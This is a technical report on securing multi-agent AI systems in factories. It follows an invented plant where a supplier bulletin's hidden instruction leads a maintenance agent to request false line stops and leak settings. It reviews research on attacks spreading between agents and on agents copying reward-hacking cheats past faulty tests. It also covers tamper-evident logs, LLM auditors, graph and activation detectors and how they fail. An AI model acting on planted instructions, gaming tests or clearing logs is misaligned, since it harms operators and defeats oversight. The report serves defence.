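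The agents also differ in how many others they can reach. Suppose the maintenance agent sends its reports only to the coordinator and the purchasing agent. With a 0.4 chance of acceptance, its R is 0.8. If the coordinator accepts a report, it can message up to four clean agents, so its R is up to 1.6.

Matsuoka gives an example with two classes of agents, neither of which could sustain a compromise on its own. Traffic between them raises the combined figure, which serves as R, to 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside and limiting what persists in their memory reduces it to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, so the example shows only that an average can hide a dangerous link.

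*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R in simulations of 30 AI assistants that belonged to different users and were connected only by the files those users exchanged. Assistants compromised early went on to compromise an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, and R fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. The average was again misleading, because 53% of the compromised assistants compromised no others, while the top fifth of spreaders caused 69% of the spread. The three largest spreaders were the assistants whose files were read by the most others. At the example plant, the coordinator is in that position.

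Smaller simulations in the same work, with 3 to 12 assistants, measured exposure to tampered files separately from acceptance of the attack. A clean assistant that opened a tampered file accepted the attack in 69 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Only 18 to 55% of the files that clean assistants opened were tampered with, so limited exposure held back the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model, so these acceptance rates apply to a determined attacker rather than to an average malicious message.

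### Experiments with one compromised agent

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harm one bad agent can do to a small team. The study used teams of four agents for education, law, finance, healthcare and news. One of its six kinds of attack changed a single agent's instructions so that the agent gave wrong or contradictory output, and left the other three unchanged. The study ran 50 such cases with each of ten models in three arrangements of AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems.

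The attack succeeded in 20 to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the arrangement. Nearly all the failures were scored as cases where the system tried to complete the harmful task but did not manage it, rather than as refusals. In an experiment by Kavathekar and colleagues, one agent flagged an order to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

The benchmark records whether the system did harm, but not whether the altered agent compromised another agent, misled one or acted alone, so these figures do not measure R. The models, which include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also old, and newer ones may be better both at refusing a harmful task and at completing it.

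In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tracked how malicious instructions spread from agent to agent. Seven agents with different roles ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. After the agents had started a legitimate project, the researchers sent one of them a message intended to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They never sent it first to the manager, whose authority would have helped it spread, or to the robot technician, which would probably have acted on it directly. Without any defence, an average of 23% of runs across five OpenAI models ended in a simulated explosion, as did half of the runs with GPT-4o mini.

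The agents mostly passed the instructions on in their own words, so a filter that looked for the original text would have missed many of the copies.

Peigné and colleagues then tested two kinds of defence. One was a safety instruction to every agent. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the other agents. To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers sent them unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted.

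| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

On average, the instructions made the agents safer but much less cooperative, while the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. Results varied widely between models. With either instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% or lower. GPT-3.5 caused more explosions with the instructions than without them. Each combination of model and defence had only 36 runs, so a gap of two or three points between defences is weak evidence that one is better.

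At the example plant, a quality agent's request for an unscheduled machine check is unusual but harmless. If the maintenance agent turned down four in ten such requests, worn parts would stay in use and staff would probably remove the safety instruction. The vaccines look better on these numbers, but Peigné and colleagues tested them only against simple attacks. The vaccines also leave false entries in the agents' memory, which could confuse a later investigation.

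### Copying without an attacker

Bad behaviour can also spread without an attack. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to 20,111 agents in 17 experiments with six commercial models. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

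Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record showed an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat does not always stop other agents from cheating, because the rejected cheat still shows them a way past the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

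Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the others cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. The initial 11% was more than the planted agent's six neighbours, so some cheating must have started elsewhere. When the honest agents gave warnings, these kept the later figure at 12%. On a second problem every agent followed the rule, which suggests that cheating does not always carry over to new work.

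The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a ranking from one task may not hold for another.

These were programming tasks, and a factory has no exact equivalent of the faulty test. The closest parallel at the example plant is the MES, which accepts any stop request that gives a reason. If other agents can see that the MES accepts vague reasons, the quality agent might start giving vague reasons for putting batches on hold. A search for malicious instructions would find nothing, because nobody would have compromised the quality agent.

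### Whether the shape of the network matters

A manufacturer can arrange its agents around a coordinator, in a fixed sequence, or as a group whose members hand work to one another as they see fit. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which arrangement is safest.

Averaged over the ten models in the tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, one altered agent succeeded in 44% of cases with a coordinator and 47% with either of the other arrangements. This difference is too small to guide a design. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27% of cases with a coordinator and 56% in a fixed sequence. A coordinator therefore seems to help against some attacks, but Kavathekar and colleagues warn that it is also a single point of failure. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the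 experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference.

Yang and colleagues explain why such results are hard to combine. Changing how agents are arranged usually also changes what memory they share, which permissions each one holds and what a monitor can observe, so a study comparing two arrangements often can't isolate the effect of the arrangement itself. "Attack success rate" also has no fixed meaning. Studies may count messages, agents or whole runs, so 60% in one benchmark may describe a different event from 60% in another. Only 6 of the 21 evaluations that could have compared a team with a single agent did so. The other 15 cannot show that the same attack would have done less harm to an agent working alone.

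The studies support the narrower conclusion that links between agents affect how far an attack spreads and shared memory affects how long it lasts. At the example plant, listing whom each agent can message and what each recipient can do would be more useful than looking for the safest network shape.

### Agents of different organisations

All six agents at the example plant belong to one company, which can read their records, change their permissions and switch them off. Suppose an intruder is already in the pump supplier's systems when the supplier introduces a sales agent, which negotiates prices and delivery dates with the plant's purchasing agent. The sales agent's messages would carry a genuine identity and come from an approved supplier, and the only action the plant could take against the agent would be to stop dealing with it.

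*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department, sorts such cases by how much common governance the agents can rely on. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as at the example plant. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules and none controls the whole. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The purchasing agent's dealings would be federated if the plant and the supplier had agreed, for instance, how to identify their agents and report incidents. Without any agreement, they would be closer to an open environment, even though the companies had traded for years.

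Bad behaviour is also harder to recognise between companies. Reid and colleagues warn that misaligned incentives cause new kinds of failure under federated governance. If the sales agent announces that pumps are about to run short, an intruder may have sent the message, or the agent may be trying to sell pumps. Some exaggeration is normal in a negotiation, so a false claim there is a weaker sign that something has gone wrong than a false report inside the plant.

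Suppose a supplier's compromised agent deals with 200 factories, and each has a 5% chance of accepting a malicious instruction from it. Each factory faces only a small risk from this one contact, but an average of 10 factories would accept the instruction, so R for the supplier's agent is 10. No single factory can lower R by much, so the supplier has to reduce it.

There is little experimental evidence on such cases. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 used a fixed set of agents, and the other two let agents create new ones only under a single administrator. *Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closer, because its assistants had separate users and no direct channel between them. It shows that a compromise can spread from one user's assistant to another's through ordinary files. But all the assistants in each simulation ran on the same model and software, while two companies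 may use different ones.

The plant can still control its end of the exchange. It could restrict the purchasing agent to fixed fields such as part number, quantity, price and delivery date, which would leave little room for hidden instructions. A false price would still get through, but the agent's spending limit would cap the loss on each order. The purchasing agent could also pass only those fields to the other agents, and none of the supplier's text. A service bulletin doesn't fit these fields, so the maintenance agent would still have to read it.

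## Acting outside the monitoring boundary

On Wednesday morning, the engineer at the example plant has a complete list of the five stops and no reason to doubt any of them. OWASP's T13 covers agents that act outside "normal monitoring boundaries" but does not define the phrase, and it is not clear that the phrase fits an agent whose stop requests are all logged.

The monitoring boundary separates the actions and data flows that an operator's monitoring both records and checks from all others. Recording alone is not enough, because a log of the stop requests does little to reveal the attack if nobody compares them with one another or with the state of the pumps.

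### Three situations

An action can escape monitoring because the plant has no record of it, because the record looks legitimate on its own, or because the agent can change the record.

Tools are a common reason for missing records. ASD's ACSC warns that tools perform many of an agent's actions and may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary. The agent's log records the tool call and its input values, but the tool is a separate program and may open files or contact other computers without the log recording it. A compromised agent could use such a tool to leak data, or a malfunctioning tool could leak it by accident.

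A record can also contain too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see that the call happened but cannot reconstruct it. The example plant's log of supplier messages has the same flaw because it omits the messages' text.

More logging does not help when the record is already complete and looks legitimate. The manufacturing execution system (MES) records each stop request and checks who sent it, but nothing at the plant checks five requests together, so a pattern across them falls outside the monitoring boundary.

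In the third situation, the agent can alter or delete the evidence, as the update agent did when it cleared the firewall logs at an insider's request. The maintenance agent cannot edit the MES log, but it can rewrite its own working record, which is the only place where the hidden instruction appears next to the stop requests. Agent software often has the model condense this record when it grows long, and the summary may omit the bulletin even if nobody meant to hide it.

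| Step at the example plant | What the engineer can look up | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| The maintenance agent follows the hidden instruction | The bulletin, and the agent's working record | The agent can change the record |
| It asks for five stops | Time, sender, line and reason | Looks legitimate |
| It sends fault reports to other agents | Nothing, as the plant does not log messages between agents | No record |
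| The scheduling agent moves jobs | Each change in the MES | Looks legitimate |
| The purchasing agent orders spare pumps | Each order, with supplier and price | Looks legitimate |
| The maintenance agent sends process settings to the supplier | Sender, recipient and time | Looks legitimate; no record of the text |
| The intruder collects the settings | Nothing, as this happens on the supplier's systems | No record |

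The plant could close some of these gaps by logging more, including the text of messages that leave the company. It cannot close the last gap, because that activity happens on someone else's computers.

### Records that an agent cannot change

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
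- At level 2, a chain of hashes links the entries.
- At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

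If someone changes the reason for Monday's second stop, that entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Recomputing the fingerprint breaks the link to the next entry, so they would have to recompute every later fingerprint too. An intruder who controls the whole log could do this, so the plant needs signatures or a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine.

In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of just 8.3 milliseconds. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

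OWASP also recommends signed logs that nobody can alter. ASD's ACSC advises operators to give agents no write access to logs and to require human approval for any request to delete log entries. These measures prevent later changes to an entry, but if the maintenance agent gives a false reason for a stop, the log will still record it.

The agent's memory needs the same protection as its actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes writing an audit record whenever the software condenses an agent's working record, merges notes into long-term memory or rolls the agent back to an earlier state. At the example plant, such records could show when the bulletin's instruction entered the agent's memory. The researchers tested their software in controlled runs with deliberately inserted faults, so its performance in live use is uncertain.

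Fuller logs have drawbacks too. ASD's ACSC notes that agents' long reasoning chains produce very large logs, much of them repetitive, which makes useful signals harder to find. The logs can also be sensitive. If the plant stored the full text of its supplier messages, the log would contain the melt temperatures and pressures the intruder wanted, so the plant would have to restrict access to it.

### Checking a reason against the machine

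More detail in a log helps only if it lets someone test a claim. Nian and colleagues point out that checking a rule against a log can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or be inconclusive. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

Suppose the example plant has a rule that the maintenance agent may stop a line for vibration only if a sensor has exceeded its warning limit. The agent stops a line and enters "rising vibration in pump" in the MES log, without naming the sensor or the period. An engineer might work out what the agent meant, but a program could not check whether it had followed the rule. If the MES required the sensor's name, the reading and the time, a short program could fetch the raw data from the historian and compare it with the log entry.

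This check is strong because the agent can read the historian but cannot write to it. If the vibration was flat before a stop, the agent's reason was false. The comparison does not have to delay the stop, because the MES can stop the line first and the program can alert an engineer a minute later if the data contradict the reason. In the invented attack, the plant would then lose one stop's worth of production before someone investigated.

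Other claims have their own independent evidence:

- Oil temperature has a sensor, and the pump's power use should change if the pump is really struggling.
- An order for a spare pump should match a fault that an engineer has confirmed.
- A technical question to a supplier should match an open work order.

The check will not settle every case. A reading close to the limit may or may not justify a stop, and no sensor can confirm an "unusual noise". The check also cannot distinguish malice from error, but both need an engineer's attention.

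### Rules and baselines

The simplest detectors compare an agent's actions with fixed rules or with a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what the agent normally does. A rule can cover a single event, such as a stop request outside working hours, or a sequence, such as an external document followed by a stop request. ASD's ACSC recommends using rules or baselines to trigger alerts or pauses.

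Suppose the example plant's two lines together average two maintenance stops a week, or about 0.57 in any two days. If stops occurred independently, the chance of five or more in two days would be about 1 in 3,200, so a baseline would clearly flag the attack by the fifth stop. The third stop would be a much weaker signal, because the chance of three or more in two days is about 2%, and this would happen three or four times a year without any attack.

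Real stops are not independent, because a worn pump may fail several times in a row. A cluster of stops suggests something is wrong with either the pump or the agent, and the vibration data can help determine which.

Baselines are also weak against an attacker who takes over a trusted identity. ASD's ACSC warns that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss such deception until a confirmed anomaly appears. If a plant builds the baseline while an agent is already compromised, the baseline will include the attack as normal behaviour.

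### A second model as auditor

Rules cannot anticipate every harmful action, so some systems use another language model to judge an agent's behaviour. That model can consider the agent's task and earlier steps, but using it on every action is expensive. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use rules to select suspicious actions before they run, then have an auditing model examine each one alongside the agent's recent record.

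They tested this on recorded runs of agents doing office tasks in a simulated company. The agent had done something unsafe in 81 of the 149 test runs.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Model checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Rules choose what the model audits | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The combined method cut the cost by more than two-thirds and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs. This was partly because the benchmark recorded browser clicks by an element's number instead of the button's text, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked.

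The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table. The 5.9% comes from 68 safe runs, 4 of which were wrongly flagged. On a separate validation set, the same method wrongly flagged 8 of 33 (24.2%). A plant that planned its staffing around the lower rate could easily get several times as many false alarms as it expected.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a case similar to the pump attack, in which a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed and presented this as routine maintenance. The method flagged every attack run in this simulation and in a second one about a stolen key. The auditing model's safety guardrails sometimes made it refuse to read a malicious record. The researchers counted each refusal as an alarm, which is sensible because the refusals occurred mostly on malicious runs.

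### Graphs of who messages whom

An auditor that looks at one agent may miss an attack that passes through several. Graph detectors instead represent the whole system as points joined by links. In *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each point is one agent in one round of work, linked to the same agent's next round and to any agent that used its message.

The detector first uses a small neural network to give every point a risk score based on the agent's reply. A language model then follows the links from the three riskiest points and reads the messages, memory and tool outputs it finds. A second language model judges which points are harmful and whether the trouble came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. The system then repairs the earliest harmful points and reruns the work that depended on them.

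Yan and colleagues tested the detector on teams of agents in four arrangements, with five attack settings based on quiz questions, mathematics, tool use and poisoned documents. Depending on the setting, attacks succeeded against 23–56% of agents without a defence and 5–21% with the detector. The share of tasks in which the team withstood the attack rose from 43–77% to 75–97%. The researchers use this share to measure the effect on the team's work and do not list a separate completion rate in the main results.

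Those results also lack a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many harmless actions a plant's staff would have to investigate. Two published cases give some idea of how the detector behaves. In one, three of eight agents were attackers, and the risk scores flagged them. In the other, the scores flagged only honest agents that the attackers had misled. The language model still traced the attack back to every attacker, but it also wrongly identified one innocent agent as an attacker.

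To use such a detector, the example plant would have to start logging the messages between its agents. The graph would show that the fault reports, rescheduled jobs and pump orders all trace back to the maintenance agent, and perhaps to the bulletin. A link in the graph shows that one agent used another's message, but does not prove the message caused what followed. Yang and colleagues suggest testing the suspected cause by replaying the run with a step changed or removed.

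### Readings of a model's internal activity

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study presented in July, tested whether activations reveal a compromised agent even if its messages look normal.

Their detector, AcMAS, takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each reply. It first averages them over about 100 replies from clean runs to get a normal pattern, *m*. For each new reply, with activations *h*, it computes a distance:

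distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *m*)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Identical directions give a distance of 0, and the detector raises an alarm when the distance exceeds about 0.12. The calculation takes a few milliseconds.

The tests covered three kinds of attack (hidden instructions, manipulated tool outputs and poisoned memories) across five sets of tasks, with 0 to 40% of agents compromised. The detector caught 92 to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of clean ones. It shifts a flagged agent's activations back towards the normal pattern and has the agent answer again, rather than removing it. Teams completed 96 to 100% of their tasks this way, and attacks succeeded in 2 to 5% of cases instead of 85 to 91%.

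"Completed" means only that the team produced a final answer. The researchers also checked correctness on the mathematics problems, where 81.3% of answers were right under attack with the correction, compared with 9.0% under attack with no defence and 82.8% without an attack.

When agents worked in fixed rounds, G-Safeguard, an older graph detector, caught about 80% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 20 to 26% of clean ones. When each agent acted whenever it had something to do, G-Safeguard caught 49 to 55% and wrongly flagged 45 to 50%, which is little better than chance. This matters for factories because their agents respond to events instead of taking turns. Yan and colleagues built their graph from rounds, so their results may also be too optimistic for a factory, although their detector has a different design.

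Activation readings can become very unreliable when the agents' work changes. Xu and colleagues built a pattern of normal activations from quiz questions and then gave the agents tool-using tasks. The detector flagged every clean reply. Adding 100 clean examples of the new work to the 100 old ones did not help, and the false-alarm rate fell to 7% only after 300. Discarding the old pattern and building a new one needs only 50 to 100 examples. A plant that introduces a new product or gives its agents new duties might have to rebuild the pattern each time, and would have to be sure that no agent was compromised while it collected the examples.

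The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A plant can get these from an open-weight model running on its own computers, but usually not from a commercial model it rents over the internet. Xu and colleagues leave open how well the detector would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

None of these three studies used industrial data. Their agents answered quiz questions, solved mathematics problems, did office work or handled simulated security alerts. The results show that the methods can detect compromised agents in principle, but a plant would have to measure its own false-alarm rate on real maintenance requests, job changes and supplier messages.

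### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the six agents at the example plant take 5,000 actions a day, counting every database query and message, and 5 of them are hostile. A detector catches 95% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 4,995 × 0.01 = 49.95
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 ÷ 54.7 = 8.7%

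The plant gets about 55 alarms, of which about 9% are real. Investigating all of them would take one person about nine hours, at ten minutes each.

That result is for a day under attack. On any other day there are about 50 alarms, all of them false. If the plant had two attack days in a year, only about 1 in 1,900 of that year's alarms would be real. Staff who had dismissed thousands of alarms would probably dismiss the next one too.

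The published tests do not show this problem, because attacks were common in them. Of the 63 runs that Zhang and colleagues' combined method flagged, 59 (94%) were unsafe. The next table applies measured rates to the plant's 5,000 actions. The comparison is rough because the studies counted whole runs or agents' replies, not single actions.

| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Alarms a day | Real |
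|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 55 | 8.7% |
| Activation readings, best test | 95% | 4% | 205 | 2.3% |
| Activation readings, worst test | 92% | 7% | 354 | 1.3% |
| Rules and auditing model | 72.8% | 5.9% | 298 | 1.2% |
| Auditing model on every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 593 | 0.7% |

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 5 hostile actions, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would raise it only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would have a much larger effect. The plant would get about 10 alarms a day, and nearly half would be real.

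The plant can also check fewer actions. Suppose only 300 of the 5,000 actions can do serious damage, such as stop requests, batch holds and messages to suppliers, and all 5 hostile actions are among them. The original detector would then raise about 8 alarms, of which 62% would be real. This assumes that the detector is as accurate on those 300 actions as on routine queries. It may be less accurate, because unusual but legitimate requests are concentrated there. The other 4,700 actions would also go unchecked.

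Another option is to check each alarm against independent evidence, which for stop requests could be the vibration data. If this check removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 10 alarms would remain, and nearly half would be real.

Grouping alarms by agent also helps, because an engineer can investigate five alarms about one agent together. Once an alarm proves real, the plant has to decide how to isolate the agent and recover.

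### When the monitor shares the agent's weaknesses

A second model used as an auditor may make the same mistakes as the agent, because it reads much of the same material, including text from outside the company, and may have learned from similar training data. Yang and colleagues warn that agents with the same model, prompt or source of information can behave alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

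If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 20%, and the second monitor adds nothing.

The experiments give some reason to think that a monitor can still be useful when its model is similar to the one the agents use. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both the working agents and the final diagnosis, and the defence still worked well. The diagnosing model had a different task and more evidence, which probably helped. But the attacks targeted the working agents and not the monitor, so the result does not show how the monitor would hold up against a direct attack.

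Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, though two companies' models can still share a weakness. Using different evidence is likely to help more. ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. If the auditor at the example plant reads only the maintenance agent's fault report, it may accept the report for the same reasons the purchasing agent did. A program that compares the report with the pump's vibration readings contains no language model, so the wording of a bulletin cannot change how it makes the comparison. It would still fail if the sensor were faulty or if someone tampered with the historian, but the maintenance agent cannot cause either.

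## Unauthorised physical actions and the safe way to stop a factory

The vibration check would show that the maintenance agent's reasons were false, but only after a line had stopped. The example plant stops first and checks later, on the assumption that a needless stop only reduces output. That is nearly true of a moulding line but false for some other processes. Even where it is true, the attacker may only want to reduce output.

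### From the agent's request to the machine

A stop request at the example plant reaches the machine in four steps. The maintenance agent calls a tool that sends the MES a line number and a reason. The MES checks the sender, logs the request and signals the supervisory software to start the line's normal stopping sequence. The supervisory software passes the command to the controllers. The controllers let the part in the mould finish, then switch off the pumps and heaters in a fixed order.

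| Layer | What it could refuse | Why it let Monday's first stop through |
|---|---|---|
| MES (level 3) | A request from the wrong sender, without a reason or above a set limit | The sender and reason were in order, and the plant had set no limit |
| Supervisory software (level 2) | A command from any program other than the MES, or for a line under manual control | The command came from the MES, and the line was running automatically |
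| Controllers (level 1) | Steps in the wrong order | The MES used the normal sequence |
| Motors, valves and heaters (level 0) | Nothing | They follow the controllers |
| Safety system (separate) | Nothing, as it acts only when a reading crosses a limit | A line that is standing still crosses no limit |

According to the European Commission's guide to EU machinery law, if parts of a machine have to stop in a particular order, the control system must ignore a stop signal that breaks it. Checks like this establish whether a line can stop safely at that moment, but nothing below the MES checks whether the line needs to stop. The MES is therefore the last place where a limit on stop requests could work.

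More safeguards would apply to a changed setting. Suppose an agent could set the temperature of the hydraulic oil, much as the agents at Jingzhou adjust moulding machines. The controller could reject a value outside the tested range, and the safety system would act if the oil overheated anyway. The controller would still accept a value that was within the range but wrong for the part, and the machine would produce scrap.

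Starting a machine is more dangerous to people than stopping one. The European Commission lists unexpected starts among the common causes of serious machinery accidents. As a general rule, a machine may start, or restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately uses a control made for that purpose. Automatic restarts are legal only if they create no hazard. Stop controls must take priority over start controls.

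These rules make a machine easy to stop and hard to start, which protects anyone who may have a hand inside it. They also help an attacker who can only stop machines. The maintenance agent can halt line 1 with a single message, but an operator then has to inspect the machine and confirm that nothing is wrong before restarting it.

### Planned stops, emergency stops and trips

The maintenance agent asks for a planned stop, in which the normal controls halt a line in an orderly way. Planned stops happen for repairs, product changes and the end of a shift.

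An emergency stop is for immediate danger. One person triggers it manually, as Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* explains, usually by pressing a red button on a yellow background. The button stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The European Commission describes emergency stops as a back-up to guards and other protection, because they help only after something has gone wrong.

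A trip is an automatic stop by the safety system, which engineers in the process industries call a safety instrumented system. This system raises alarms as well as tripping the plant, according to Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems*.

None of the six agents at the example plant can press an emergency button or access the safety system. An agent with control over settings could still cause a trip by pushing a temperature past its limit. The safety system would correctly record the temperature as the reason for the trip, so an engineer might start by looking for a broken heater.

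The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, also sorts stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the European version:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately, so the machine stops without control.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped under control, then cuts it.
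- Category 2 stops the machine under control and leaves the power on.

A motor that still has power can brake a heavy rotor that may otherwise coast for minutes, so cutting the power first is not always the quickest way to stop. After a category 2 stop, the machine can restart quickly, but a control fault might also start it unexpectedly, so the European Commission requires the control system to monitor the standstill. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is not permitted for shutting down a machine when there is danger.

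An emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". On some machines, a faster stop would make the machine unstable or break parts off it. The law does not require an emergency stop device on these machines, but their normal stop control must be easy to find and reach.

### Safe states and the Triton attack

A safe state is a condition in which a process will not injure anyone or damage its surroundings. For a conveyor belt, that usually means standing still with the power off. Other processes may need a pump to keep running or a valve to stay open, so engineers have to define the safe state for each process.

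IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Under both standards, safety functions should be independent enough of the normal controls that a fault in those controls cannot disable them. In a simple arrangement, the controller reads one temperature sensor and switches the heater on and off, while the safety system reads a second sensor and can cut the heater's power through a separate switch.

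Independence matters because it allows engineers to multiply probabilities. Suppose the controller overheats the oil once in ten years on average, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred:

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

If the two failures are unrelated, the oil would overheat without a trip about once in a thousand years. If one intruder can reach both systems, the second failure may be certain once the first has happened, which would make overheating without a trip as likely as such an intrusion.

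This came close to happening at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. The attackers moved through the plant's office and OT networks to its safety system and installed malware called Triton, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Triton altered the software in the safety controllers' memory and gave complete remote control of them to the attackers, who could then have prevented a trip when the plant needed one. The US government attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

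Triton contained bugs, and when several safety controllers detected an anomaly, the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware, which had not yet taken full effect. The controllers responded as a safety system should, but the plant also escaped partly because the attackers made mistakes. The attackers later got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

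Triton is evidence that a separate safety system offers little protection if attackers can reach it over the network. The FBI advises operators to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets and keep their engineering computers off every other network. Programs that need safety data should receive it through a one-way gateway. The maintenance agent at the example plant could then read the safety system's temperatures but would have no route back to change its limits.

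### When an abrupt stop does harm

Some processes continue after their controls switch off. A glass furnace holds molten glass that can solidify, and some chemical reactions release heat that speeds them up. The table compares these with a packaging line, where almost everything can stop at once.

| Process | What a sudden loss of power could do | Safer state after an ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|
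| Packaging line | Spoil the packs that were being sealed | All movement stopped, power off |
| Glass furnace | Let the glass solidify and the brick lining crack as it cools | No new material, burners holding the temperature |
| Reactor with a heat-releasing reaction | Stop the cooling and stirring while the chemicals keep reacting | No new chemicals, cooling and stirring still on |

Even for one process, the right response depends on the fault. If the flame in a gas furnace goes out, the safety system should cut the gas immediately, because unburned gas can explode. But if an agent has only flagged a possible worn fan bearing, cutting the gas immediately could needlessly ruin the furnace.

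The example plant's moulding lines are more like the packaging line, and stopping them puts nobody in danger. However, a stop leaves hot plastic in the machine, where it degrades if left too long, and the first parts made after a restart may be scrap. Because part of the cost comes after each stop, five short stops can cost more than one long one.

Under EU machinery law, a power failure must not lead to a dangerous situation, so designers use brakes and clamps that engage when the power goes off. They may also need a reserve supply to keep pressure or temperature within safe limits. If a machine meets these rules, stopping it suddenly should be safe, at least for people.

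However, this protection covers danger but not lost output or spoiled material. It also does not help if the control system orders a cooling pump to switch off, because a reserve supply only keeps the pump running through a power cut. The European Commission names cooling systems and dust extractors as functions that may have to keep running after an emergency stop. At the example plant, the energy agent can adjust the ventilation, so its limits must include a minimum ventilation level that keeps the air safe to breathe.

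### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown

In September 2025 a conventional cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) led to one of the most expensive factory shutdowns on record. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack "shut down JLR's assembly lines". However, JLR (2025) stated in its quarterly results that it stopped production itself, and that its first action was to shut down all its systems worldwide.

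JLR's UK factories stopped production for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. Production restarted in phases from 8 October and returned to normal by mid-November. The company recorded £196 million in costs from the cyber attack for the quarter to September, and JLR (2026) reports a further £64 million for the next quarter. Revenue in those quarters fell by 24% and 39% from a year earlier, but JLR also attributes the falls to US tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

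The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack on JLR cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers whose own systems had not been attacked. The estimate may be somewhat high, because the Centre thought full recovery might take until January 2026. The estimate also depended on whether the attack had reached JLR's operational technology, which the Centre did not know.

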